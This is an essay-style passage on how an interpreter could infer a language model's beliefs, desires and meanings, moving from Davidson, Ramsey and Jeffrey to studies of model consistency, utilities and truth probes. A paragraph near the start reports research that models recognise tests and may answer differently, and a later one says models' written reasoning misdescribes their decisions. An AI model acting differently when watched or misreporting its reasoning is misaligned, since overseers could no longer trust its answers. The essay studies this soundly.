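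Whether consistent answers show understanding depends on what the machine has learnt. An engineer could add a few lines of code that divide any set of probabilities by their total. The system with the two tickets would then report 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 0.60 and 0.55, and nobody could make money from it in this way, but it would understand no more about delays than before. If training had taught it more about how delays relate to other things, it should also do better on questions unlike those in training, such as whether a passenger with a 20-minute connection should worry. The interpreter therefore needs to know which checks the engineers used and choose different ones.

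She must also consider that a machine may answer differently when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance. A list that pairs each question with its negation is particularly easy to recognise as a test. She would do better to collect the machine's answers from ordinary bookings over several weeks and then look for contradictions.

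## Evidence from choices

Suppose the machine tells the traveller that the 8:30 to Turin is rarely late. If it wants to inform her, it probably believes that the flight is usually on time. If the airline has set it up to fill empty seats on the 8:30, it might say the same thing while believing that the flight is often late. And if it uses "rarely" to mean "less than half the time", it may believe that the flight is late two days in five.

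So what a machine says depends on what it believes, what it wants and what its words mean, and an interpreter can't observe any of these directly. The "gavroo" example seemed to have only two unknowns, meaning and belief, because the speaker was plainly sincere. But calling him sincere already assumes that he wants to tell the truth.

The interpreter can learn more about the machine's desires from its choices. Suppose it books the 8:30 flight for a client with a connection to catch, although the 10:15 is cheaper. It may think that the 8:30 is more likely to arrive in time, or it may book early flights for everyone. The interpreter can tell it that this client has no connection. If it then books the 10:15, the connection was probably its reason for choosing the 8:30. She can also tell it that the 8:30 has been late all month and see whether it switches. Many combinations of belief and desire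 could explain a single choice, but far fewer could explain a long series of choices in which she changes one detail at a time.

This still assumes that the machine understands "connection" and "late" as she does. Davidson pointed out that people who test theories of choice usually make the same assumption about their subjects, because they describe the options in words. He wanted to show that an interpreter could in principle work out beliefs, desires and meanings together, starting from choices between sentences that she doesn't yet understand. He called this the Unified Theory.

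### How Ramsey separated belief from desire

Davidson took his model from the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who showed in 1926 how to measure beliefs and desires using only simple choices.

Suppose a passenger prefers a window seat to a middle seat, and an experimenter offers her two bets on a coin. With one, she gets the window seat if the coin lands heads and the middle seat if it lands tails. The other bet reverses the seats. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The experimenter can then conclude that her degree of belief in heads is 0.5, without knowing how much she prefers the window seat.

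He can then use the coin to measure her desires. He offers her an aisle seat for certain, or a toss of the coin between the window and the middle. If she is indifferent, the aisle seat is halfway between the others in value. If he scores the window seat at 1 and the middle seat at 0, the aisle seat gets 0.5. With more tosses, he can divide the scale as finely as he likes.

With this scale, he can measure her other beliefs. He offers her the window seat if it snows in Oslo tomorrow and the middle seat if it doesn't. If she likes this offer exactly as much as a seat she values at 0.2, she gives snow a probability of 0.2, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

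The method works only if her choices are consistent. If she prefers the window to the aisle, the aisle to the middle and the middle to the window, no scores will reproduce her choices. Ramsey set out such conditions and showed that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were weighting the value of each outcome by its probability.

It also helps that she doesn't care about the weather in Oslo. If the bet were on whether her own flight would be late, she might turn it down because she hates to think about delays. Davidson also faced the difficulty that an interpreter can't offer someone a bet without knowing their language, because she would have to explain that the seat depends on the snow.

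### Jeffrey's method without bets

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a way to do without bets. In his theory, probabilities and values both belong to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. If two propositions A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their separate desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

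des(A or B) = [prob(A) × des(A) + prob(B) × des(B)] / [prob(A) + prob(B)]

A tautology is a sentence that is true whatever happens, such as "Either the airline upgrades me or it doesn't". It isn't news at all, so Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0. Let A be "The airline upgrades me", and suppose that for some passenger A has a desirability of 3 and not-A has −1. "A or not-A" is a tautology, so if p is the probability she gives to A, the weighted average must come to 0:

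3p − (1 − p) = 0

This gives 4p = 1, so p = 0.25. The passenger would be delighted by an upgrade and only slightly disappointed without one, which makes sense if she didn't expect it. If not-A had a desirability of −9, the same calculation would give 3p − 9(1 − p) = 0, or p = 0.75. She would be very disappointed not to get the upgrade, because she expected it.

The calculation assumes that the passenger is rational in three ways: she values an uncertain prospect at the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes, her probabilities for A and not-A add up to one, and she finds logically equivalent sentences equally desirable. It follows that A and not-A can't both be better than a tautology, or both worse. If A had a desirability of 3 and not-A had 1, with the tautology at 0, the equation would be 3p + (1 − p) = 0, and p would be −0.5, which is not a probability.

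Her preferences give only an order, so the interpreter needs many comparisons to arrive at numbers like 3 and −1. Even then, more than one set of numbers may fit. The upgrade could instead have a desirability of 3 and its absence −2, which makes the probability of the upgrade 0.4, with every other desirability and probability adjusted to match. The passenger's order of preference would stay the same, provided that everything she considers was above −5 on the old scale.

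Davidson thought this looseness was appropriate, since he had already accepted that more than one interpretation could fit what a speaker says. But whichever of two days is hotter in Celsius is also hotter in Fahrenheit, whereas 0.25 and 0.4 seem to be different degrees of confidence. Once an interpreter understands the speaker's language, she could offer bets of Ramsey's kind to find out which is right.

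### Finding a connective

Jeffrey's method uses a person's preferences between propositions, but an interpreter who knows which propositions someone is choosing between already understands him. Davidson therefore replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter can't yet translate. Her evidence is that the speaker prefers one sentence to be true rather than another, or is indifferent between them. To use Jeffrey's formulas, she has to know which sentences are negations of others and which are tautologies, so she needs to identify the speaker's words for "not", "and" and "or".

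Suppose the speaker often joins sentences with the word "nulk". The interpreter assumes that the truth of "S nulk T" depends only on whether S and T are true, but she doesn't know how. Davidson's method can tell her whether it means "not both". This would be a useful discovery, because logicians can define the other connectives from that one:

| English | With "nulk" meaning "not both" |
|---|---|
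| not S | S nulk S |
| S and T | (S nulk T) nulk (S nulk T) |
| S or T | (S nulk S) nulk (T nulk T) |

She takes any sentence of the form "T nulk U", calls it W, and forms the long sentence "W nulk (W nulk W)". If "nulk" means "not both", the long sentence means that W and not-W aren't both true, which is a tautology. For any sentence S, a rational speaker will never rank both S and "S nulk S" above the long sentence, or both below it.

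Davidson's result is that this also works in reverse. If the speaker's preferences follow this pattern for all sentences, and he doesn't find every sentence of the form "S nulk S" equally desirable, then "nulk" can only mean "not both". We can see why by trying some other meanings:

- **"And".** "S nulk S" would mean the same as S, and the long sentence would mean "T and U". Suppose T is "I lose my passport", U is "I miss my flight" and S is "The airline upgrades me". The speaker would prefer both S and "S nulk S" to the long sentence, which breaks the pattern. "Or" fails in the same way.
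- **"If".** Every sentence of the form "S nulk S" would be a tautology, so he would find them all equally desirable.
- **"Neither ... nor".** The long sentence would be a contradiction, and Davidson assumes that nobody can choose to make a contradiction true.

No interpreter could check every sentence, so her evidence would support this reading of "nulk" without proving it.

### From preferences to meanings

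Once the interpreter has identified the logical connectives, she can find the speaker's tautologies, set their desirability at 0, and calculate the probability and desirability of all his other sentences. At this stage she might know that he gives "Gavroo" a probability of 0.9 and would rather it were false, without knowing what it is about.

She finds out by watching what changes his probabilities. If "Gavroo" becomes more probable for him whenever a hare runs past and less probable when the field is empty, she can tentatively take it to mean that a hare is there. The logical patterns among sentences he accepts help her find his words for "all", "some" and "is the same as". For sentences further from observation, she looks at what he treats as evidence. If a sentence becomes more probable for him when he finds droppings and chewed bark, it may mean that hares have been here.

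Davidson didn't believe that anyone interprets people in this way. Real interpreters start with many assumptions about what others want and believe, and he thought they were right to. He wanted to show that preferences, together with the events that cause them, contain enough information to determine beliefs, desires and meanings as far as anything determines them.

An interpreter still has to recognise that the speaker prefers one sentence true to another before she knows what either means. Davidson admitted that this preference is itself a psychological state, and not a simple one, but he answered that if she detected it wrongly, she would get nonsense. An example supports his answer. Suppose a machine always picks the longer of two sentences on a screen, and she takes its picks to be preferences. If S is short, the machine would pick the long sentence over both S and "S nulk S", and the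 pattern would fail at once.

Human speakers would also fail, though less badly. Davidson acknowledged that the theory, taken strictly, is true only of perfect logicians, and people often like an option less when it is described in different but equivalent words. The interpreter would have to attribute some departures from the pattern to error, and Davidson sets no limit on this either.

### Sixteen questions about each case

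Researchers who study language models usually take the model's words to be English, so they start much later in Davidson's sequence, with only belief and desire left to infer. Smolin and Wilder, whose three descriptions of a decision about kidney disease appeared earlier, asked whether a single degree of belief could account for everything a model said and decided about a case.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, each case was a real patient from an American health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, the cases came from games of Werewolf between language models, in which some players are secretly werewolves and try to eliminate the others. The model saw everything one of the other players could see, and the question was whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about two conditions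 in a social science experiment, and the question was which would produce the higher average result.

Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from the model for each case. Three were estimates of the probability, given as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening the patient, and the remaining 12 were four decisions made under each of the three descriptions.

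We can check that the descriptions are equivalent. Suppose the model gives a patient's having the disease a probability of p.

- **Threshold.** The instruction is to screen if p is at least one third.
- **Costs.** Missing a case counts double, so the expected cost of not screening is 2p and that of screening is 1 − p. Screening is better if 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means that p is greater than one third.
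- **Bet.** With two points to gain and one to lose, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p), which is positive if p is greater than one third.

If the gain or the cost is r instead of 2, the model should act when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. If a model follows the instructions and screens a patient when r is 9 but not when r is 4, an observer can infer, without asking it for a number, that it gives the disease a probability between 10 and 20 per cent.

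The bet has the same form as Jeffrey's equation for the upgrade, where 3p − (1 − p) = 0 gave p = 0.25. But Davidson's interpreter has to infer the desirabilities from the speaker's preferences, whereas Smolin and Wilder wrote them into the instructions.

### One number behind the answers

Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number between 0 and 1 lay behind a model's 16 outputs about a case, and they interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. They called this number latent because they inferred it from the outputs and didn't treat any one answer as the belief. Each answer could also vary by chance.

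They had to restrict how the number could relate to the answers. Otherwise its digits could simply list them, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it would predict every decision perfectly without being anything like a belief. So they required that a stronger belief in the disease always make the model more likely to recommend screening or to accept the bet. For each type of decision, they used this formula:

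log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of the belief

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The number b is positive. Together, a and b determine how strong the belief must be before the model is more likely to say yes than no, and a larger b makes the change from no to yes more sudden.

They fitted these numbers to some of the cases and used them to predict others. In one test, they inferred the belief from the three answers about probability and predicted the 13 decisions. In another, they inferred the belief from the decisions and predicted the answers.

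The main measure of success was concordance, which is the proportion of pairs of patients, one whom the model chose to screen and one whom it didn't, in which the prediction ranks the screened patient higher. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and those for less capable models scored much lower. A more complicated formula, or a second latent number, hardly improved the predictions.

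In the harder tests, Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of the three descriptions and predicted decisions under the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the other. The predictions remained very accurate for the most capable models, even when the description and the domain were both new, but became considerably worse for weaker models. So an observer can use a strong model's decisions about werewolves to help predict how it will turn a belief about a patient into a bet, which she could not do if she had only a rule that applied to kidney patients.

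### What the predictions leave open

These results are good evidence that the concept of belief is useful for predicting what capable models do. They also partly meet Davidson's requirement that beliefs fit together with actions. It is a further question whether having a belief involves anything more than being predictable in this way.

High concordance doesn't require the beliefs to be true, since a model that was confidently wrong about every patient could be perfectly predictable. Smolin and Wilder did check whether the models' decisions contained information about the right answers that the inferred beliefs had missed, as they would if a model's choices picked out ill patients better than its inferred beliefs did. They found little sign of this for the most capable models.

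The questions are also narrow, since each concerns a state with two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, and each case stands alone. Holism requires a belief about kidney disease to be connected with beliefs about kidneys, blood and doctors, and the experiment doesn't test these connections. A hospital spreadsheet that added up a patient's risk factors and compared the total with the stated threshold would do very well in the medical domain. It couldn't interpret a transcript of Werewolf, so success across all three domains is stronger evidence of belief than success in one, but people have beliefs about far more than three domains.

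All the choices were verbal. No patient was tested as a result, and the points in the bets couldn't be exchanged for anything. The prompts asked the model to reason before it answered, so it could estimate a probability, compare it with the threshold, and write down the result. This is a good way to act on a belief, but it doesn't show that the model would do the same during a long task where nobody had stated the threshold.

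A model's reasoning also affects its answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An interpreter who wants to explain a decision should therefore look at answers from the same conversation as the decision, whether she concludes that the believer is the model or the conversation.

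Finally, the experiment doesn't show that the models want anything. The instructions specified how bad each mistake was, and the models mostly followed them. A travel agent can likewise work out the best flight for a client whose wishes she doesn't share. To learn about a model's own desires, researchers need to give it choices without telling it what to value.

### Whether models' preferences fit together

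In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options.

They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. Since the models weren't perfectly consistent, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these to the choices:

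P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. If x averages 2, y averages 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This fitted the larger models' choices well. Their choices were also seldom circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Deciding each pair by coin toss would produce circular choices in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. For the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent.

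Mazeika and colleagues also tested a formula close to Jeffrey's. The value a model placed on a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the probability-weighted average of the values it placed on wins by the individual candidates. When they asked open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

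Some of the values were disturbing. According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

But a consistent ranking need not express any values. A machine that always chose the option that came first in the alphabet would never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make a similar criticism in *Incoherent Values?*, arguing that the real test of a preference is whether it extends sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first when that outcome has more of what makes it desirable.

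They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variations on each, three worse and three better. A ladder of this kind might run from a drug that eases an illness for an hour to one that cures it. They compared all seven versions with each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against a statement if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The pass rates for three sizes of one model were as follows:

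| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more coherent, but the largest model was less coherent than Mini. This is evidence against the claim that coherent values simply emerge as models grow.

Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict. A ladder fails if the model chooses one version 10 times out of 20 and the next better version 9 times. This may partly explain why so many ladders failed although *Utility Engineering* found so few circles. Small fluctuations are more likely to reverse the order of neighbouring versions of the same outcome, which are close in value, than of two outcomes picked at random, which are often far apart. Another model also helped decide which versions counted as better, so a model that disagreed with it might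 fail without being incoherent. But these explanations become less plausible the more often a model prefers an hour's relief to a parrot and the parrot to a cure.

### Choices that the model did not have to make

The answers may also depend on whether the model is forced to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. In their own experiments with opinion surveys, changing only the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and let them answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly for their preferences, models gave one of these neutral answers at least 48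 per cent of the time, and some did so every time.

Swapping the order of the options partly solves this problem. A model that always picks option A when it doesn't care will choose each outcome half the time, and the fitted utilities will be equal. But if it settles such cases by some irrelevant feature of the wording, it will seem to have preferences it lacks. Ramsey's method depends on finding out when someone is indifferent, and Davidson's evidence includes cases in which the speaker doesn't mind which sentence is true. An interpreter who makes a machine choose every time has to use the pattern of its choices to guess when it is indifferent.

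A model can also judge what someone else would prefer. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models make numerical judgments about a person's preferences for flights, flats and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. For example, a model might estimate that the traveller would pay €30 more for the 8:30 flight than for the 10:15, and €30 more for the 10:15 than for the noon flight, but only €20 more for the 8:30 than for the noon flight. This inconsistency is a fault in the model's beliefs about the traveller, not evidence about the model's own preferences.

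### Preferences that move nothing

On Davidson's account, a desire is something that can combine with a belief to make an agent act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences do this. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, using outcomes such as saving people of a certain nationality or animals of a certain species. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average, so by this standard the preferences were highly coherent.

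They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the texts in pairs without knowing which outcome went with which text. These judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference either.

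When Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to make a great effort, judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time, so the models weren't already doing their best. Some of what the models read about the sponsor also affected their work, which got worse when the money would go to something harmful.

Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. Someone who doubts that her essay will save anybody has no reason to work harder on it, however much she cares about saving lives. The effect of harmful causes is some evidence against this, but it may have come from training that makes models reluctant to help with anything that sounds harmful, whether or not they believe it is real. Weak desire and weak belief can produce the same behaviour, which is the problem Ramsey and Davidson began with. The interpreter would need a case in which the model had good evidence that its work made a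 difference. With the booking machine, for example, she could show it that clients whose flights it checks carefully miss fewer connections, and see whether it then checks more carefully for the outcomes it says it prefers.

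## Evidence from inner workings

Suppose the booking machine does well on everything the traveller can check from outside. Its answers are consistent, it responds when the airline cancels her flight, and it takes more care when a mistake would make her miss a connection. Then an engineer explains how it works inside. Could anything he tells her be a good reason to conclude that it has no beliefs?

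### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defended what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever. He argued against a definition in the spirit of Turing's test, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

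Block's counterexample is a machine that can hold a conversation for up to an hour. People could type only finitely many series of sentences in that time. A huge team of programmers could in principle list them all and keep those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

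His argument is then short:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types.
2. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only finds its place in a list of replies that other people thought of.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
4. A person with the same capacity is intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on how something produces its replies.

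Block thinks that if engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. But if the lookup machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

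Block allows that a thinker may work differently from us. He imagines Martians who share our journals and films but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be absurd to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour does not count as intelligent.

### How long the list would be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible series is then

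(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Not all of these conversations are sensible, and Block describes a smaller version in which the programmers store only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. But the interrogator contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, so the programmers would still have to prepare for (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

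Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone claims that intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, one conceivable machine that has this capacity but lacks intelligence refutes the claim. He also considers adding to the definition that the replies must not come from a search that grows out of control in this way. That would concede his point, because it puts a condition on how the machine works inside.

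This is a good answer to the constitutive claim, but it doesn't refute the evidential claim. If the traveller talks for an hour with a machine that fits into a building, she can be sure that it isn't looking up whole conversations, because no building could hold the list of them. A language model with a trillion parameters is also far too small to hold the list, so it has to work out its replies. A long and varied conversation is therefore good evidence that any machine we might actually meet is not like Block's.

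The evidence is weaker if the conversation is short or the standard is low. Block points out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A fairly small list and some tricks like ELIZA's might therefore be enough for a machine that only had to do as well as most people.

### Whether contact with the world would expose it

Block's typing machine would fail Davidson's open test almost at once. Its reply to "Is it raining?" depends only on what the interrogator has typed, so the answer wouldn't change when the rain stopped. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, also argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, makes it unintelligent. If the fault shows in the machine's behaviour, someone who defends purely behavioural tests can say that Block's interrogator didn't observe enough.

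Block anticipated this, and argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different signals. His Martians might have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of possible series in a lifetime. In principle, programmers could therefore list every possible series of sights, sounds and touches, and store a sensible movement or remark for each. A robot with this list would pass all the interpreter's tests with cups and candles, although it is no more intelligent than the typing machine.

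Davidson could still say that the robot lacks the history that thought requires. But this doesn't help someone who wants to judge machines by their present behaviour alone, since that behaviour is faultless in the robot's case.

Requiring a history of dealing with things may not even help Davidson for long. After a year in the kitchen, the robot has met hundreds of cups and dogs. Because its list covers whole series of signals, what it does today depends on what it met last month, and it will greet the neighbour's new puppy by name. From the outside, it has such a history and seems to have learnt from it. Anyone who denies that it has learnt anything must appeal to its inner workings and say that the puppy changed only the robot's place in the list.

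So a defender of behaviour can either accept that the robot has beliefs or admit that one fact about its inner workings could outweigh all the behavioural evidence. The second seems much more sensible, and it makes little practical difference, since nobody will ever meet the robot. Davidson did write, however, that he would not think differently about people's thoughts if each of us turned out to contain billions of tiny intelligent creatures whose actions added up to ours. But those creatures would be responding to events as they happened, whereas Block's programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Davidson could therefore still deny that a robot working from their list has beliefs.

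### What one can learn from a program

The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, reached a stronger conclusion than Block. He imagined sitting in a room with an English rulebook for responding to Chinese symbols, which he can recognise only by their shapes. By following the rules, he answers written questions from people outside as well as a native speaker would, although he understands no Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Davidson agreed that rules about the form of symbols do not connect them with things, but he inferred less from this. In *Representation and Interpretation*, he says that a device may mean something by its symbols even if its program doesn't specify what they mean. It follows only that knowing the program is not enough to know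 what the device means. Searle denied that adding cameras and arms to the room would produce understanding, but on Davidson's view it could.

Davidson argues that even if a thinking computer existed and we knew its program completely, we wouldn't then know what it thinks. His first reason is that a program specifies a device's inputs, its outputs and the steps in between by their form. Like the rule that worked equally well for "Turin" and "Blick", it contains nothing that connects its symbols with cities. Knowing the program is therefore enough to explain why the device prints certain marks, but not to show that the marks carry information about flights, or any information at all.

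Davidson thought that Tarski had settled the matter by proving that a language as rich as English can describe its own syntax but cannot, without contradiction, define truth for its own sentences. The proof uses a version of the liar paradox. If the language had a predicate that applied to all and only its true sentences, one could use it to form a sentence L that means "L is not true". If L is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. Syntax raises no such difficulty, since one can describe any sentence by spelling it out.

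The theorem shows that nobody can define truth for a rich language using only the resources of that language, and so certainly not in terms of spelling and grammar. It doesn't rule out working out what a machine thinks from its program together with knowledge of what is going on around it, so it proves less than Davidson's argument might suggest. Davidson limited his claim to understanding that comes from the program alone.

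### Why norms keep the two descriptions apart

Adding facts about the surroundings would not have fully satisfied Davidson, because he also thought that no further information could remove the difference between mental and physical concepts. Scientists usually replace everyday causal concepts with better ones. For example, saying that salt dissolves because it is soluble explains very little, and chemists who know how salt is made up no longer need the word "soluble". Someone might hope that neuroscientists or engineers will replace "believes that it is raining" in the same way.

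Davidson thought that descriptions of a machine's inner workings could not identify its beliefs without changing the subject to something other than belief. An interpreter has to find someone reasonable to identify their beliefs, so concepts such as consistency and plausibility help to determine which belief a state is. These concepts have no place in a description of a program or a nerve cell.

Davidson illustrated the result with a man who counts sheep to get to sleep. A few goats slip in among the sheep, and the man forgets the words "sheep" and "goat". He can still number the animals and say that 3, 9, 10 and 11 belong together. But he can't say that goats have horns, and he can't tell from his list whether animal 13 belongs with those four. Similarly, Davidson thought that each particular belief is identical with some physical state, but that we may have no general way to pick out beliefs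 that it is raining by their physical descriptions. He accepted that there are rough connections between the physical and the mental, such as the effects of drugs on alertness, and expected scientists to find better ones.

Davidson was thinking of a program whose programmer intended certain parts to be like thoughts. Nobody intends a particular number in a language model to stand for Turin, and in one way this strengthens his point. The numbers are as formal as any program, and they don't even have a programmer's labels to suggest what they are for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of English* also showed that training on a language with quite different meanings could produce exactly the same numbers.

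But it is an open question whether a trained network is as disorderly as the drowsy man's list. Suppose researchers found a formula that separated a network's states when it reads true statements from its states when it reads false ones, and that the formula also worked for statements they hadn't used to find it. They could then apply it to a new case, the equivalent of animal 13. The formula would probably be a rough rule with exceptions, which Davidson could accept, but it would make the network's inner workings much more useful to an interpreter than his example suggests.

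### Lewis's Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter far more information than Davidson did. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of every particle in his body, his entire past, and what he would do in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone could discover them in practice. He used the all-knowing interpreter only to make the question vivid.

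David Lewis proposed six principles for working out what a person, Karl, believes, wants and means. Karl should mostly believe and want what he ought to, given his evidence and upbringing. His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. He should mostly use his language truthfully. The rules that give his sentences their meanings should be finite and fairly simple. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. They should also be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

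These principles concern Karl's evidence, actions and speech, and none concerns anything inside his head. So although Lewis lets the interpreter look inside, she has nothing in particular to look for, and Block's robot could satisfy all six principles if it lived a life like Karl's.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis gave inner states a larger role. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a mass-produced pocket calculator, a certain hardware state counts as having 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Lewis thinks that a defective calculator in the same state still has the number in its register, even though the state does something different in that calculator. Likewise, Karl might want to be famous even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire, because he is in a state that amounts to wanting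 fame in most people.

On this view, an individual's inner states can count for more than his behaviour in determining what he believes, as long as such cases are exceptional. Lewis can therefore attribute beliefs to Ellis's secretive man, whose thoughts nobody could work out from anything he does. If the man's brain is in the state that, in the rest of us, is the belief that it is raining, he believes that it is raining.

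This is harder to apply to machines, because one has to decide what kind of thing the machine is. Copies of the same language model are clearly the same kind of thing, but undamaged copies also behave alike, so comparing them corrects very little. For a model with a new design, there may be nothing to compare it with.

### From Karl to language models

David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares these two projects. Chalmers describes Davidson's interpreter as restricted to behaviour. This is a little too narrow, since she also observes what is happening around the speaker and may need to know his past, but Chalmers is right that she doesn't look inside the speaker, whereas Lewis's interpreter may. Chalmers adds a third project, computational interpretation, in which the researcher tries to work out a system's propositional attitudes from the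 algorithm it runs, its inner states, inputs, outputs and history, and the relevant facts about its environment. Engineers can inspect every number in a language model, whereas nobody has complete knowledge of a human brain, so Lewis's thought experiment can partly be carried out in practice on machines.

Chalmers aims for a system that keeps a running log of another system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win. The logging system has to identify whole propositions, not just active concepts, because the concepts of killing and of humans are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". It also has to identify the attitude taken to a proposition, since a system that represents an earthquake may be predicting it or trying to cause it. To avoid arguing about minds, Chalmers is willing to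 start with a looser notion of attitude, one that even a thermostat could satisfy.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers points to evidence that this written reasoning is an unreliable log, because it often misdescribes why the model gave an answer and leaves out much of what affected it. It is also part of the model's output, so an interpreter has to interpret it too.

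Chalmers deals with Davidson's point about syntax by including the environment. His researcher works out what a state means from what in the world causes it and what it causes in turn, rather than from the numbers alone. Most theories of mental content appeal to these causes and effects.

### Looking for truth inside a network

Researchers usually use a probe, a small separate program, to find out what information a network's states carry. They give the network many statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and record the numbers it computes partway through processing each one. They label each set of numbers "true" or "false" and train the probe to predict the labels from the numbers alone. If the probe also labels new statements correctly, the network's numbers must carry some information that correlates with truth.

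One of the clearest results comes from a 2023 experiment described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026). Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from games of Othello, without giving it the rules or describing the board. They then used probes to predict from the model's inner states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The predictions were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board.

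A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To check this, the researchers altered the inner state so that it corresponded to a white piece on a certain square instead of a black one. Chalmers reports that the model then chose moves more appropriate to a white piece there. So the state both carried information about the square and affected the model's moves.

Truth in general has been harder to find than the colour of a square. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review the attempts. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on affirmative statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that the probes did not carry over to negated ones. A finding by Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation. They found two "directions" connected with truth, where a direction is a fixed way of combining the network's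 numbers into a single score. One goes with truth in general. The other reverses when a statement contains a "not". In a simplified form:

| Statement | Truth | General score | Score that reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
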